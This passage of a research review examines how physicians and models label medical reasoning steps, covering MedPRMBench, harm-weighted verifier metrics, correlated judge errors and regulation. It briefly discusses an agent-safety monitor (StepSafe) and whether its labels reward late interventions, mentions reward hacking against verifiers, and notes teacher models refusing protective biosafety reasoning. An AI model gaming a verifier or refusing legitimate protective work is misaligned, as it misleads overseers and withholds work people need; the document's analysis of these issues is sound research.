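Choosing the physicians more carefully would not raise the ceiling on agreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explain only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The criterion explains 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case and how a physician read it. Giving physicians more information might help a little. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

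A model's score also depends on which physicians it is compared with. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same 82,500 criteria. A judge model's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. Both studies used grades of whole replies, so neither shows how often physicians disagree about single steps.

### Useful labels that people dispute

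A student model can learn a lot from labels that people often dispute, so agreement with specialists and usefulness in training are separate questions. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both for a simpler task than labelling steps. Their models read a medical claim and an article's abstract, then rate how well the article supports the claim on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement.

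GPT-4o-mini wrote the claims, a search program found related articles, and three models voted on the label for each pair of claim and article, producing 1.5 million labelled examples. To check the labels, three annotators with biomedical training graded 100 examples independently, then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. The synthetic labels matched the consensus exactly in 74 cases. The annotators' initial answers matched it in 54, 57 and 69 cases, even though they had helped to form it.

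This is a good result for the synthetic labels, but it doesn't show that they beat specialist judgement, because the annotators were not specialists in each claim's field. Much of the disagreement was also about degree. When the researchers merged "strong" and "partial" grades, the synthetic labels matched 87 times and the annotators 73 to 78 times. With only 100 examples, the lead over the best annotator could be chance. The sample also came from pairs that had already passed the models' vote, so it probably left out some of the hardest pairs.

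Training on the labels raised the accuracy of two small models with 3 billion parameters from about 51% to 73% on five benchmarks, level with GPT-5 and other large models. One of them did less well when searching for rare errors. It checked 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines and flagged about 5% as contradicting the guideline's claim, but two reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 100 flagged cases they read. The others included badly worded claims, cases where the abstract left out too much, and the model's own mistakes.

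### How MedPRMBench was built

The most detailed comparison for steps comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*. Their benchmark tests whether a model can find errors in medical traces, and it also includes a training set. The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, built it as follows:

1. They collected about 226,000 questions from seven medical datasets and kept those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least half of eight attempts.
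2. One dataset, MedCaseReasoning, came with reasoning written by experts. For questions from the other six, three models took turns writing a trace until one reached the right answer.
3. Models turned the generated traces into evidence graphs, much as in Mu and colleagues' method. They also marked which steps in each trace were important for safety or necessary for later steps.
4. Guided by these marks, models rewrote each trace to insert one or more of 14 types of error. A program compared the two versions to find which steps had really changed.
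5. Physicians reviewed the original reasoning and the labels on the altered trace.

Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidates, and a second physician checked nearly every review. The finished dataset has 13,370 questions, each with a sound trace and an altered one, and 6,500 of these questions form the test. An altered trace has 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong.

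Two physicians independently annotated the same 1,000 candidates and agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each physician would be right on about 92% of steps, and a perfect model would agree with either of them at that same rate.

The true ceiling may be lower. Both physicians started from the same proposed labels, and a label stood unless the physician corrected it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the traces from scratch. The sample also contained only expert-written reasoning. Nobody measured agreement on the model-written traces, which matter more to a developer who plans to use synthetic data.

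Physicians found errors in 17.7% of the unaltered expert-written traces and 5.3% of the model-written ones. This favours the models, but the two sets of traces answered different questions, and the model-written traces had already passed an answer filter. Errors in the models' fluent prose may also have been harder to spot.

### Scores on the test

The main measure is PRMScore, the average of two F1 scores:

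PRMScore = ½ × F1 for erroneous steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

F1 for erroneous steps is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are erroneous and the share of erroneous steps that are flagged. F1 for correct steps is calculated the same way. Suppose 38 of 100 steps are erroneous, and a PRM flags 29 of them along with 3 correct steps. Its F1 is 0.83 for erroneous steps and 0.91 for correct ones, so its PRMScore is about 87. A model that marks every step on the test as correct scores 38.5.

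Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as a process reward model (PRM) on the training set and compared it with other models. The middle columns describe steps in the altered traces.

| Model | PRMScore | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
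| Yun and colleagues' Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |

The trained PRM found slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4, so its lead comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Prompted judges seem to apply a stricter standard for errors than physicians do. In the audit of medical distillation, for example, Kimi marked far more of the teacher's steps as wrong than the clinician did. Training on the dataset fits a PRM to these physicians' standard.

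The comparison is uneven because the trained PRM was trained on 13,740 traces from the same pipeline and the other models were trained on none. Med-PRM may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it the question and trace in their own format, apparently without the retrieved passages it normally uses. Still, a small model came closer to the physicians' labels than the best prompted model in the study, so a hospital with reviewed training data may not need a large judge.

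### What did physician review add?

To find out what the physicians contributed, the researchers also trained PRMs on the original automatic labels for the same questions. The top two rows are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | PRMScore | Erroneous steps flagged | Sound traces with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, with physician review | 86.5 | 76.7% | 2.1% |
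| Inserted errors, no physician review | 84.8 | 70.1% | 5.6% |
| No inserted errors | 38.5 | 0% | 0% |

Synthetic construction may account for nearly all of the improvement. The same Qwen model scored 57.5 with prompting alone, so training without physician review accounts for about 27 of the 29 points it gained. The bottom row is a poor baseline because a PRM trained without any erroneous steps learns to pass everything. At one minute a step, two physicians reading both traces for all 6,870 training questions would need about 4,000 hours. A research group that only wants a higher average score could reasonably skip the physician review.

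The other reading is that review adds something that construction lacks. Without review, the PRM's detection rate for erroneous steps was 6.55 percentage points lower, and it wrongly flagged 56 of every 1,000 sound traces instead of 21. These differences matter much more to a clinic than 1.7 points of PRMScore.

The benefit of physician review may come from catching errors that spread. In one test example, an altered trace includes an invented blood test result at step 5 and relies on it again at steps 8 and 9, yet still reaches the correct diagnosis. A physician can catch a step that became unsound because of an earlier alteration, but the automatic labels can miss it because they mark a step as erroneous only if its text changed. This would fit the finding that PRMs trained with and without review were equally good at locating the first error in a trace, since review probably helped them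 find mostly later errors.

The experiment may overstate the benefit of physician review because physicians also reviewed the test labels, which gives a PRM trained on reviewed labels an advantage in learning their conventions. It may also understate the benefit because the version without review used only questions that had survived the full review process. A developer with no physicians would also have trained on the candidates that this process removed.

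### The errors that the PRM misses

The PRM's accuracy varied widely between the 14 types of error:

| Type of error | How the pipeline makes it | Share of these steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Deletes a step that later ones need | 53.4% |
| False medical claim | Replaces a fact | 67.2% |
| Missed safety check | Removes the check | 68.8% |
| Inconsistency | Makes steps contradict each other | 71.3% |
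| Wrong timing | Reverses the order of events or causes | 73.6% |
| Wrong context | Ignores the patient's circumstances | 81.0% |
| Incomplete differential | Drops possible diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Overconfidence | Adds an overconfident claim | 86.3% |
| Invented information | Fabricates a finding | 86.4% |
| Circular argument | Uses the conclusion as a premise | 91.5% |
| Redundancy | Adds a needless step | 94.6% |
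| Distraction | Adds a misleading detail | 95.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | Treats one valid option as the only one | 96.8% |
| Wrong number | Alters a value | 97.5% |

The PRM does best on errors where the pipeline adds or changes something visible, such as a number, and worst on omissions and mistakes that only medical knowledge reveals. Step 3 of the chest-pain trace belongs with the errors it handles worst, because the step makes a false medical claim and removes the reason for a safety check.

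Training on more examples of an error type that a PRM detects poorly can greatly improve detection. The researchers trained one PRM without any traces that contained a missed safety check, and another with the same number of similar traces removed at random, which left most of the safety examples in place. The second PRM flagged 20.2 points more of the safety errors. The same experiment on missing prerequisites gave a gain of 7.4 points.

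The average score, PRMScore, rose by only 0.6 points with the safety examples and did not change with the prerequisite examples, while false alarms on sound traces increased by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. A developer who chose training data by PRMScore alone could easily have discarded the safety examples as being of little use.

### Letting models overrule physicians

Three models vote on whether a physician's correction is sound, and the pipeline drops the candidate if fewer than two approve it. This removed 1,600 candidates, almost 11% of the total.

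Zheng and colleagues used the vote to guard against individual physicians' mistakes and overly strict criticism, which is reasonable when two physicians disagree on 15% of steps. But the vote also removes cases in which the physician is right and most of the models are wrong. For example, if a physician corrects the claim that a normal X-ray excludes dissection, but two of the three models make that claim, the question is dropped from both training and testing. Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that this will happen more often than if the models' mistakes were independent.

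GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted on physicians' corrections to the error labels, and the researchers dropped any question on which at least two of the models rejected a correction. They later tested the same three models on the remaining questions. The filter probably gave the models an advantage, which would make synthetic judgement look closer to specialist judgement than it is. The advantage can't have been decisive, though, because Gemini scored only 63.6.

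A third physician could have settled the disputed cases instead. At the same rate of one minute per step, reading 1,600 pairs of traces would have taken about 470 hours, a small addition to the time the physicians had already spent. The researchers plan to release the physicians' original annotations and the models' votes, so other groups could try different rules. The 1,600 disputes might be the most informative part of the project, since they are the cases where physicians and models clearly disagreed.

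### Are the inserted errors a fair test?

All the errors in MedPRMBench come from the construction pipeline, except any that the physicians found in the original reasoning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the PRM still needs to be tested on natural errors. Two of their checks suggest that some of the inserted errors can be recognised from their wording.

In one test, a simple classifier based on word frequencies was given single steps without the question or the rest of the trace. It scored 67.6 on a matched sample of sound and erroneous steps, where guessing would score about 50. In the other test, the researchers replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the traces unchanged. The trained PRM's verdict changed on only 3.3% of steps. Even for errors that ignore the patient's circumstances, the verdict stayed the same 96.6% of the time.

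A physician who was shown the wrong patient would change many more verdicts than that. The PRM's behaviour is partly understandable, because traces usually restate the patient's main details and the PRM may be using those instead of the question. But a trace that omits an allergy mentioned in the question is dangerous, and a PRM that makes little use of the question is poorly suited to detecting the omission.

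The PRM also found a smaller share of the errors in model-written traces (69.1%) than in expert-written ones (81.3%). This is evidence against the idea that altered model text is easier to spot. It also means the PRM's overall figure overstates how well it would work for a developer checking synthetic traces.

Some of what the PRM learned applies to natural errors, at least in mathematics. On ProcessBench, where the errors come from models' own solutions, its F1 rose from 10.8 before training to 55.3, about the same as a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But a Llama model trained on the same medical data reached only 25.2, although it did slightly better than Qwen on the medical test. Transfer from mathematics to medicine was weak, with the best mathematics PRM flagging only 31.7% of the medical errors.

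Despite its high PRMScore, the PRM helped little in choosing answers. Weighting a vote among 64 answers by the PRM's scores raised accuracy on two medical exams by 0.2 to 1.1 points over a plain majority vote. When the PRM picked a single answer, it did worse than the majority vote in five of six comparisons. This PRM found errors well without choosing answers well, the reverse of the pattern in earlier results.

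### Giving the judge a specialist's reasoning

A model judge can come much closer to specialists' judgement if a specialist has already written down what good reasoning looks like. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had ten medical experts write step-by-step reasoning for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions. Experts and a judge model then scored the reasoning of twelve models on these questions.

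When the judge's prompt included the experts' reasoning, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' scores, depending on the model that wrote the traces. The correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27 when that reasoning was left out. The judge then also scored the models far too high, with averages of 0.82 to 0.91 compared with the experts' 0.45 to 0.76. VersaPRM's judge also did much worse when it was given less information.

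The judge scores a trace by how many of the expert's steps it contains. In one example, a patient develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The expert's reasoning has three steps: the signs point to a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it in hospital, and the usual cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model's trace contained the first two steps but named a different bacterium, so it scored two out of three.

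Comparing a trace with an expert's written steps gives partial credit for sound reasoning behind a wrong answer, which an answer key can't do. But it mainly detects missing steps. A trace that included all the expert's steps plus a false claim about chest X-rays might still get full marks, and one that reached the diagnosis by another valid route could lose marks for leaving out the expert's steps.

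The method saves specialists from reading every trace, but someone still has to write the reasoning for each question. It is therefore most useful for a fixed test that developers will run on many models. In the original experiment, the judge took about 8% as long as the human evaluation, and the journal version, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2026), reports 1.4%. Using a very small judge to save more time is a poor choice, because three small Llama models gave the same traces scores of 0.70 to 0.89, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 from larger judges.

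### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model's consistency could predict its agreement with specialists, a developer might need very few specialist labels. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction for lung cancer. Thirteen oncologists read the notes of 121 patients and traced each patient's path through a treatment guideline's decision tree. Annotating each patient's case took 46.5 minutes on average and cost nearly $390, at $500 an hour.

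The study scored both the path, which resembles a sequence of steps, and the final treatment. Two oncologists annotated the same 11 patients and chose the same treatment for seven of them (64%). The best models matched the oncologist's treatment for 36% of the 121 patients. The models probably agreed with an oncologist much less often than two oncologists agree with each other, but with only 11 patients, the oncologists' true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

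To estimate accuracy without labels, the researchers ran each model several times on the same notes. They treated its most common answer as correct if at least 90% of the runs agreed, and otherwise counted the case as wrong. Across eight model settings, these estimates ranked them in nearly the same order as the oncologists' labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The estimates were typically off by 8 percentage points.

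This could help a hospital reject a clearly unsuitable model before paying oncologists to test the rest, but it is weaker evidence for choosing between good models. One model matched the oncologists for only 11% of patients. The other seven settings matched them for between 30% and 36%, a range too narrow to rank them reliably with 121 patients.

Synthetic data can also rank models well but give inaccurate estimates of their scores. One set of synthetic patients ranked the models slightly better than the consistency method did, with a correlation of 0.90, but its estimates were typically off by 43 points. No model's true score was above 36%, so a developer who relied on those estimates could have mistaken a poor model for an excellent one.

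Consistency signals exposed about 40% of the models' errors without any human labels. The other 60% would need some other check.

### Beyond medicine

These comparisons are all medical and may not hold in fields where specialists disagree for other reasons. Two lawyers can read the same clause differently because courts have not settled its meaning, and more information about the client would not resolve their disagreement. VersaPRM and Fin-PRM, the closest projects outside medicine, used models to judge the steps, so they offer little to compare.

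A developer in law or finance could get a first measurement with fairly little specialist time. Two lawyers labelling the same 500 steps at one minute a step, without seeing any proposed labels, would need about 17 hours in total. Their agreement rate would show how high a model judge could reasonably be expected to score, and the steps where both lawyers disagreed with the judge would show where it most needs correcting.

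## What changes when a missed error can cause harm?

An agreement rate weights every step equally. Suppose a verifier (any PRM or model judge that checks steps) accepts a misspelt drug name and also accepts the claim that a normal X-ray rules out aortic dissection. Both mistakes lower the agreement rate by the same amount, though only the second could kill the patient. Where errors can cause harm, a developer needs to know which errors a verifier misses as well as how many.

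### Weighting errors by harm

One way to combine the two is to estimate the expected harm from the errors that get through:

expected harm = Σ (frequency × miss rate × severity), summed over the types of error

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, uses severity weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. Two hypothetical verifiers, scored with those weights, check the same 10,000 steps, of which 260 are erroneous. Each raises 200 false alarms.

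| | Errors | Severity | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate | 50 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Severe | 10 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Expected harm | | | 242 | 164 |

Verifier A finds 91% of the errors and B finds 73%, but A lets through about 50% more harm than B. A developer who chose by accuracy, or by the share of errors found, would pick A even though it is more dangerous.

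The result depends on the weights. If a severe error were less than about 13 times as bad as a mild one, A would be the better choice. *First, do NOHARM* uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 because they kept its ranking of models stable, so they don't measure how much worse a severe harm is. It makes sense to compare verifiers under several sets of weights and distrust a ranking that changes with them.

Specialists can grade severity much faster than they can label a dataset, because they can grade types of error instead of individual steps. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated wrong next steps on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, uses a more practical test. An error is critical if a competent GP, or the next clinician to read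 the note, would plausibly act differently because of it. An error is also critical if it removes a safety net, such as an allergy record, even when the current treatment stays the same. Step 3 of the chest-pain trace is critical because a physician who believed it might skip the CT scan.

Under that rubric, a grader who can't decide between two grades gives the lower one, to avoid exaggerating the study's findings. A hospital deciding which steps to check should probably use the higher one.

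### Errors with no sentence to flag

If the chest-pain trace had never mentioned dissection, every remaining step would be true and labelled "correct", but the patient with the torn aorta would be in the same danger. A PRM can't score a missing step unless the developer adds completeness steps, as Wang and colleagues did for clinical notes, and labelling those steps requires a list of what should be included.

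*First, do NOHARM* bases that list on experts' ratings, from 1 to 9, of the possible actions in each case. A model commits a harm of omission if it fails to recommend an action rated 7 or higher, and a harm of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Harms involving actions rated at the ends of the scale count as severe.

Asking a judge for one verdict on whether anything is missing works badly. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in clinical advice, had its evaluator grade each critical action in a response and also give the reason for any omission, or "none" if the response covered everything. Of the 329 responses tagged "none", 98 had at least one action that the same evaluation graded as a miss. A judge should therefore grade each critical action separately, and a program should compute the overall verdict from those grades.

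The search method matters too. *OmitEHR* (2026) compared its own omission detector with a pipeline of model judges built on GPT-5-mini. Each system proposed ten possible omissions for each of 25 model-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians reviewed the proposals independently without knowing which system made them. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.84 of the detector's proposals per summary and 0.68 of the judges'. The difference is large, but the judges used a small model. The clinicians also often disagreed. Both confirmed only half of the detector's proposals that at least one of them confirmed. They reviewed only what the two systems proposed, so the results can't show how many omissions both systems missed.

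### When two checks share a blind spot

Adding a second check seems an obvious remedy for missed errors. If two checks each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, both miss 30%, and the second check adds nothing. When both have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, so half of the benefit is gone.

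Models' errors correlate strongly in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If checkers missed dangerous steps with the same correlations, two models would both miss about 25% of those steps, and two humans would both miss 11% to 15%. These estimates are only rough because forecasting is a different task.

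It is less clear whether choosing unrelated models helps. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more shared errors between related models, but they also found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. In one comparison, averaging 15 models did not reduce the bias, whereas independent errors would have cut it almost fourfold. The fact that a judge comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that its errors are independent, so developers have to measure the overlap.

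*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure that carries over easily. It divides the cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the cases in which at least one is wrong. For two checks on steps that specialists have found erroneous, the equivalent is:

overlap = errors missed by both / errors missed by at least one

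With miss rates of 30%, independent checks have an overlap of 18% (9 / 51) and identical ones 100%.

### One teacher for the student, the verifier and the test

The overlap is likely to be worst when a student and its verifier both learned from one teacher. A test set labelled by that teacher then hides the problem. Suppose physicians would find 100 errors in a student's traces. Of these, 40 repeat the teacher's misconceptions, such as the one about X-rays, and 60 are the student's own. One verifier trained on the teacher's step labels and another on physicians' labels:

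| | Teacher-trained verifier | Physician-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own errors caught | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Teacher's misconceptions caught | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Recall by physicians' labels | 54% | 78% |
| Recall by the teacher's labels | 90% | 80% |
| Extra "false alarms" by the teacher's labels | 0 | 30 |

The teacher's test set labels the 40 misconceptions as correct steps, so the better verifier loses points for each one it catches, and the worse verifier ranks first.

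The 40-to-60 split is pessimistic. In the audit of medical distillation, where the student's steps got worse as its answers got better, at most about a third of the student's errors could have been copied from the teacher. A teacher may also state a false claim in one trace and reject it when judging another. Even so, no amount of extra data labelled by the same teacher would reveal the 40, but having physicians label a few hundred steps without seeing the teacher's labels probably would.

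### How StepSafe made its labels

Some developers now make safety labels almost entirely with models. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that decides before each action of an AI agent whether to let it proceed, ask for clarification or stop it. The training labels mark the step at which a risk becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. GPT-5.6 proposed these labels. A second model, which saw the same evidence but not GPT-5.6's reasoning, accepted, revised or rejected each one. A program then checked that every quotation used as evidence appeared in the record.

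The second model had instructions to look for typical mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a violation, but it started from the proposed label, which makes agreement more likely. For 512 additional pairs of safe and unsafe records, GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, generated the records and reviewed the result.

Gu and colleagues checked the labels against existing benchmarks, which give each whole record a single label, safe or unsafe. For each of 14 monitors, they compared the share of unsafe records it flagged at any point with the share it flagged by the labelled harm step. The two measures ranked the monitors almost identically and differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of them.

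This comparison is good evidence that the labels don't put the harm much too early, because early labels would have made timely interventions count as misses. It is almost no evidence about labels that come too late, because the two measures would have matched perfectly if GPT-5.6 had placed every harm at the end of its record. Late labels are more dangerous because a monitor then gets credit for stopping an agent after the harm is done. One monitor flagged 43.7% of unsafe records but only 24.4% in time, so the labels can't all be late, but the comparison doesn't test whether any single step has the right label.

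The description of the labelling mentions no specialist or other human reviewer, although 36 of the 512 pairs concern healthcare and 32 concern law and compliance. A physician might disagree with GPT-5.6 about the last moment when a wrong prescription can still be stopped.

### Fields where money is not the main obstacle

A hospital can buy more of its physicians' time with a larger budget, but money helps less in hazardous biology and chemistry. None of the step-labelling projects discussed so far covers these fields, so the difficulties below are inferred from how the methods work, not measured.

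When developers train a model to help a biosafety officer review a laboratory's containment plan, the teacher model may refuse to reason about dangerous materials, even though the purpose is protective. The refused questions then drop out of the data. Partial refusals could be worse, because a teacher that avoids the hazardous part of a question may produce a smooth trace with a step missing, and a student trained on it learns to leave that step out. *IatroBench* tags omissions in medical advice as refusal, deflection, hedging or a narrowed scope. Developers could tag a teacher's traces in the same way before training on them.

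Nobody can ethically release a pathogen to see whether a containment step would have failed, so there may be no known correct answer to check rollouts against. Simulations and accident reports help only with the situations they cover. Outsiders can find errors in published medical datasets, but data on dangerous work often can't be published because the correct steps could be used to cause harm.

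Few people are qualified to review such steps, and testing a verifier requires many examples of dangerous errors. If a verifier misses none of n dangerous errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A verifier that catches all 30 errors in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of 10%, and to show that its rate is below 1%, it would have to catch about 300 without a miss. If one step in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen steps to find 300 errors, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per step. They would have to write most of the errors themselves, and inserted errors may be easier for a verifier to catch than natural ones.

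### What regulators ask about labels

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out what it wants to know about the labels behind medical AI in a draft guidance, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each case. If clinicians' judgements supply that truth, the developer should report:

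- how many clinicians took part, and their qualifications
- what information they had, and whether they saw one another's answers
- how the developer settled disagreements
- how much the clinicians' judgements varied

For data annotation in general, FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. It also recommends keeping test data away from the model's developers and generally drawing it from different clinical sites than the training data. Several of the methods described above would have difficulty meeting these recommendations. The physicians who reviewed MedPRMBench started from the same proposed labels, and a test set labelled by the student's teacher is hardly separate from the student's development.

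Under the draft, developers can use synthetic data but should fully explain how they generated it and why it suits its purpose. The draft's definition of synthetic data covers invented patients more clearly than a model's label on a real patient's trace. But that label would presumably count as annotation, and the developer would then have to describe the annotator's expertise.

None of this is binding. The draft was on the B-list of guidance that FDA planned to finalise in fiscal 2026. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes to judge risk by how far a product directs or takes action and by the consequences of a wrong output, which is close to weighting errors by severity. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion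 Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank as high risk, and sending everyone there would also count as harm. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal guidance could take years.

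Innolitics quotes the discussion paper as saying that adjudicators should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, a consultancy that has long argued for model judges, takes this as permission to use them. That may be right, but a judge distilled from the product's teacher model would be hard to call independent.

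Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they label training, validation and test data, and to examine that data for biases and gaps. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't require specialists to write the labels, but a provider of a medical system would struggle to show that its labels are as free of errors as possible if no specialist had ever checked any of them.

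These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and helping judges apply the law. The date for systems covered by EU product-safety laws is 2 August 2028, and the original Act lists medical-device law among those laws.

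The original Article 10 of the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data only in connection with privacy. It lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends this legal basis beyond high-risk systems. This legal basis doesn't address whether a synthetic step label is correct.

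### Is a synthetic check better than none?

A hospital that can't pay physicians to read its model's traces may have to choose between a verifier trained on synthetic labels and no step checking. Without checking, the miss rate in the harm formula is 100% for every type of error. The PRM trained on MedPRMBench was weak on missed safety checks but still flagged 69% of them. If it did only half as well on natural errors, it would catch about a third of the dangerous omissions. The case for synthetic labels is stronger in hazardous fields, where specialists are even scarcer.

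A verifier that misses some errors still helps if it changes nothing else, but people may behave differently once they have one. Suppose a physician who reads every trace catches 80 of 100 dangerous errors on her own. The hospital adds a verifier that flags 69 of the 100, and she deals correctly with every flag. If she stops reading the unflagged traces, 31 errors get through instead of 20. For the verifier to do no harm, she has to catch at least 11 of those 31, which is difficult if she has become used to skimming traces without flags.

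A verifier can also lead a hospital to use the model more widely. If the verifier stops 69% of dangerous errors but the hospital then uses the model for four times as many patients, 124 dangerous errors get through for every 100 that did before. Whether those patients are worse off depends on the care they would have had otherwise. For someone who would have waited weeks to see a physician, an imperfectly checked answer may still be an improvement.

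Reward hacking can also change the frequencies in the formula, so a verifier with known blind spots is safer as a way to flag possible errors than as a training reward.

A hospital can test some of this before any patient is at risk. One option in the discussion paper is shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its output. This can show which dangerous errors the verifier misses if specialists also review the traces it doesn't flag. It can't show whether clinicians would rely on the verifier too much, because they never see its output. Another option, consultations with actors playing patients, could test for overreliance if some cases contained dangerous errors that the verifier is known to miss.
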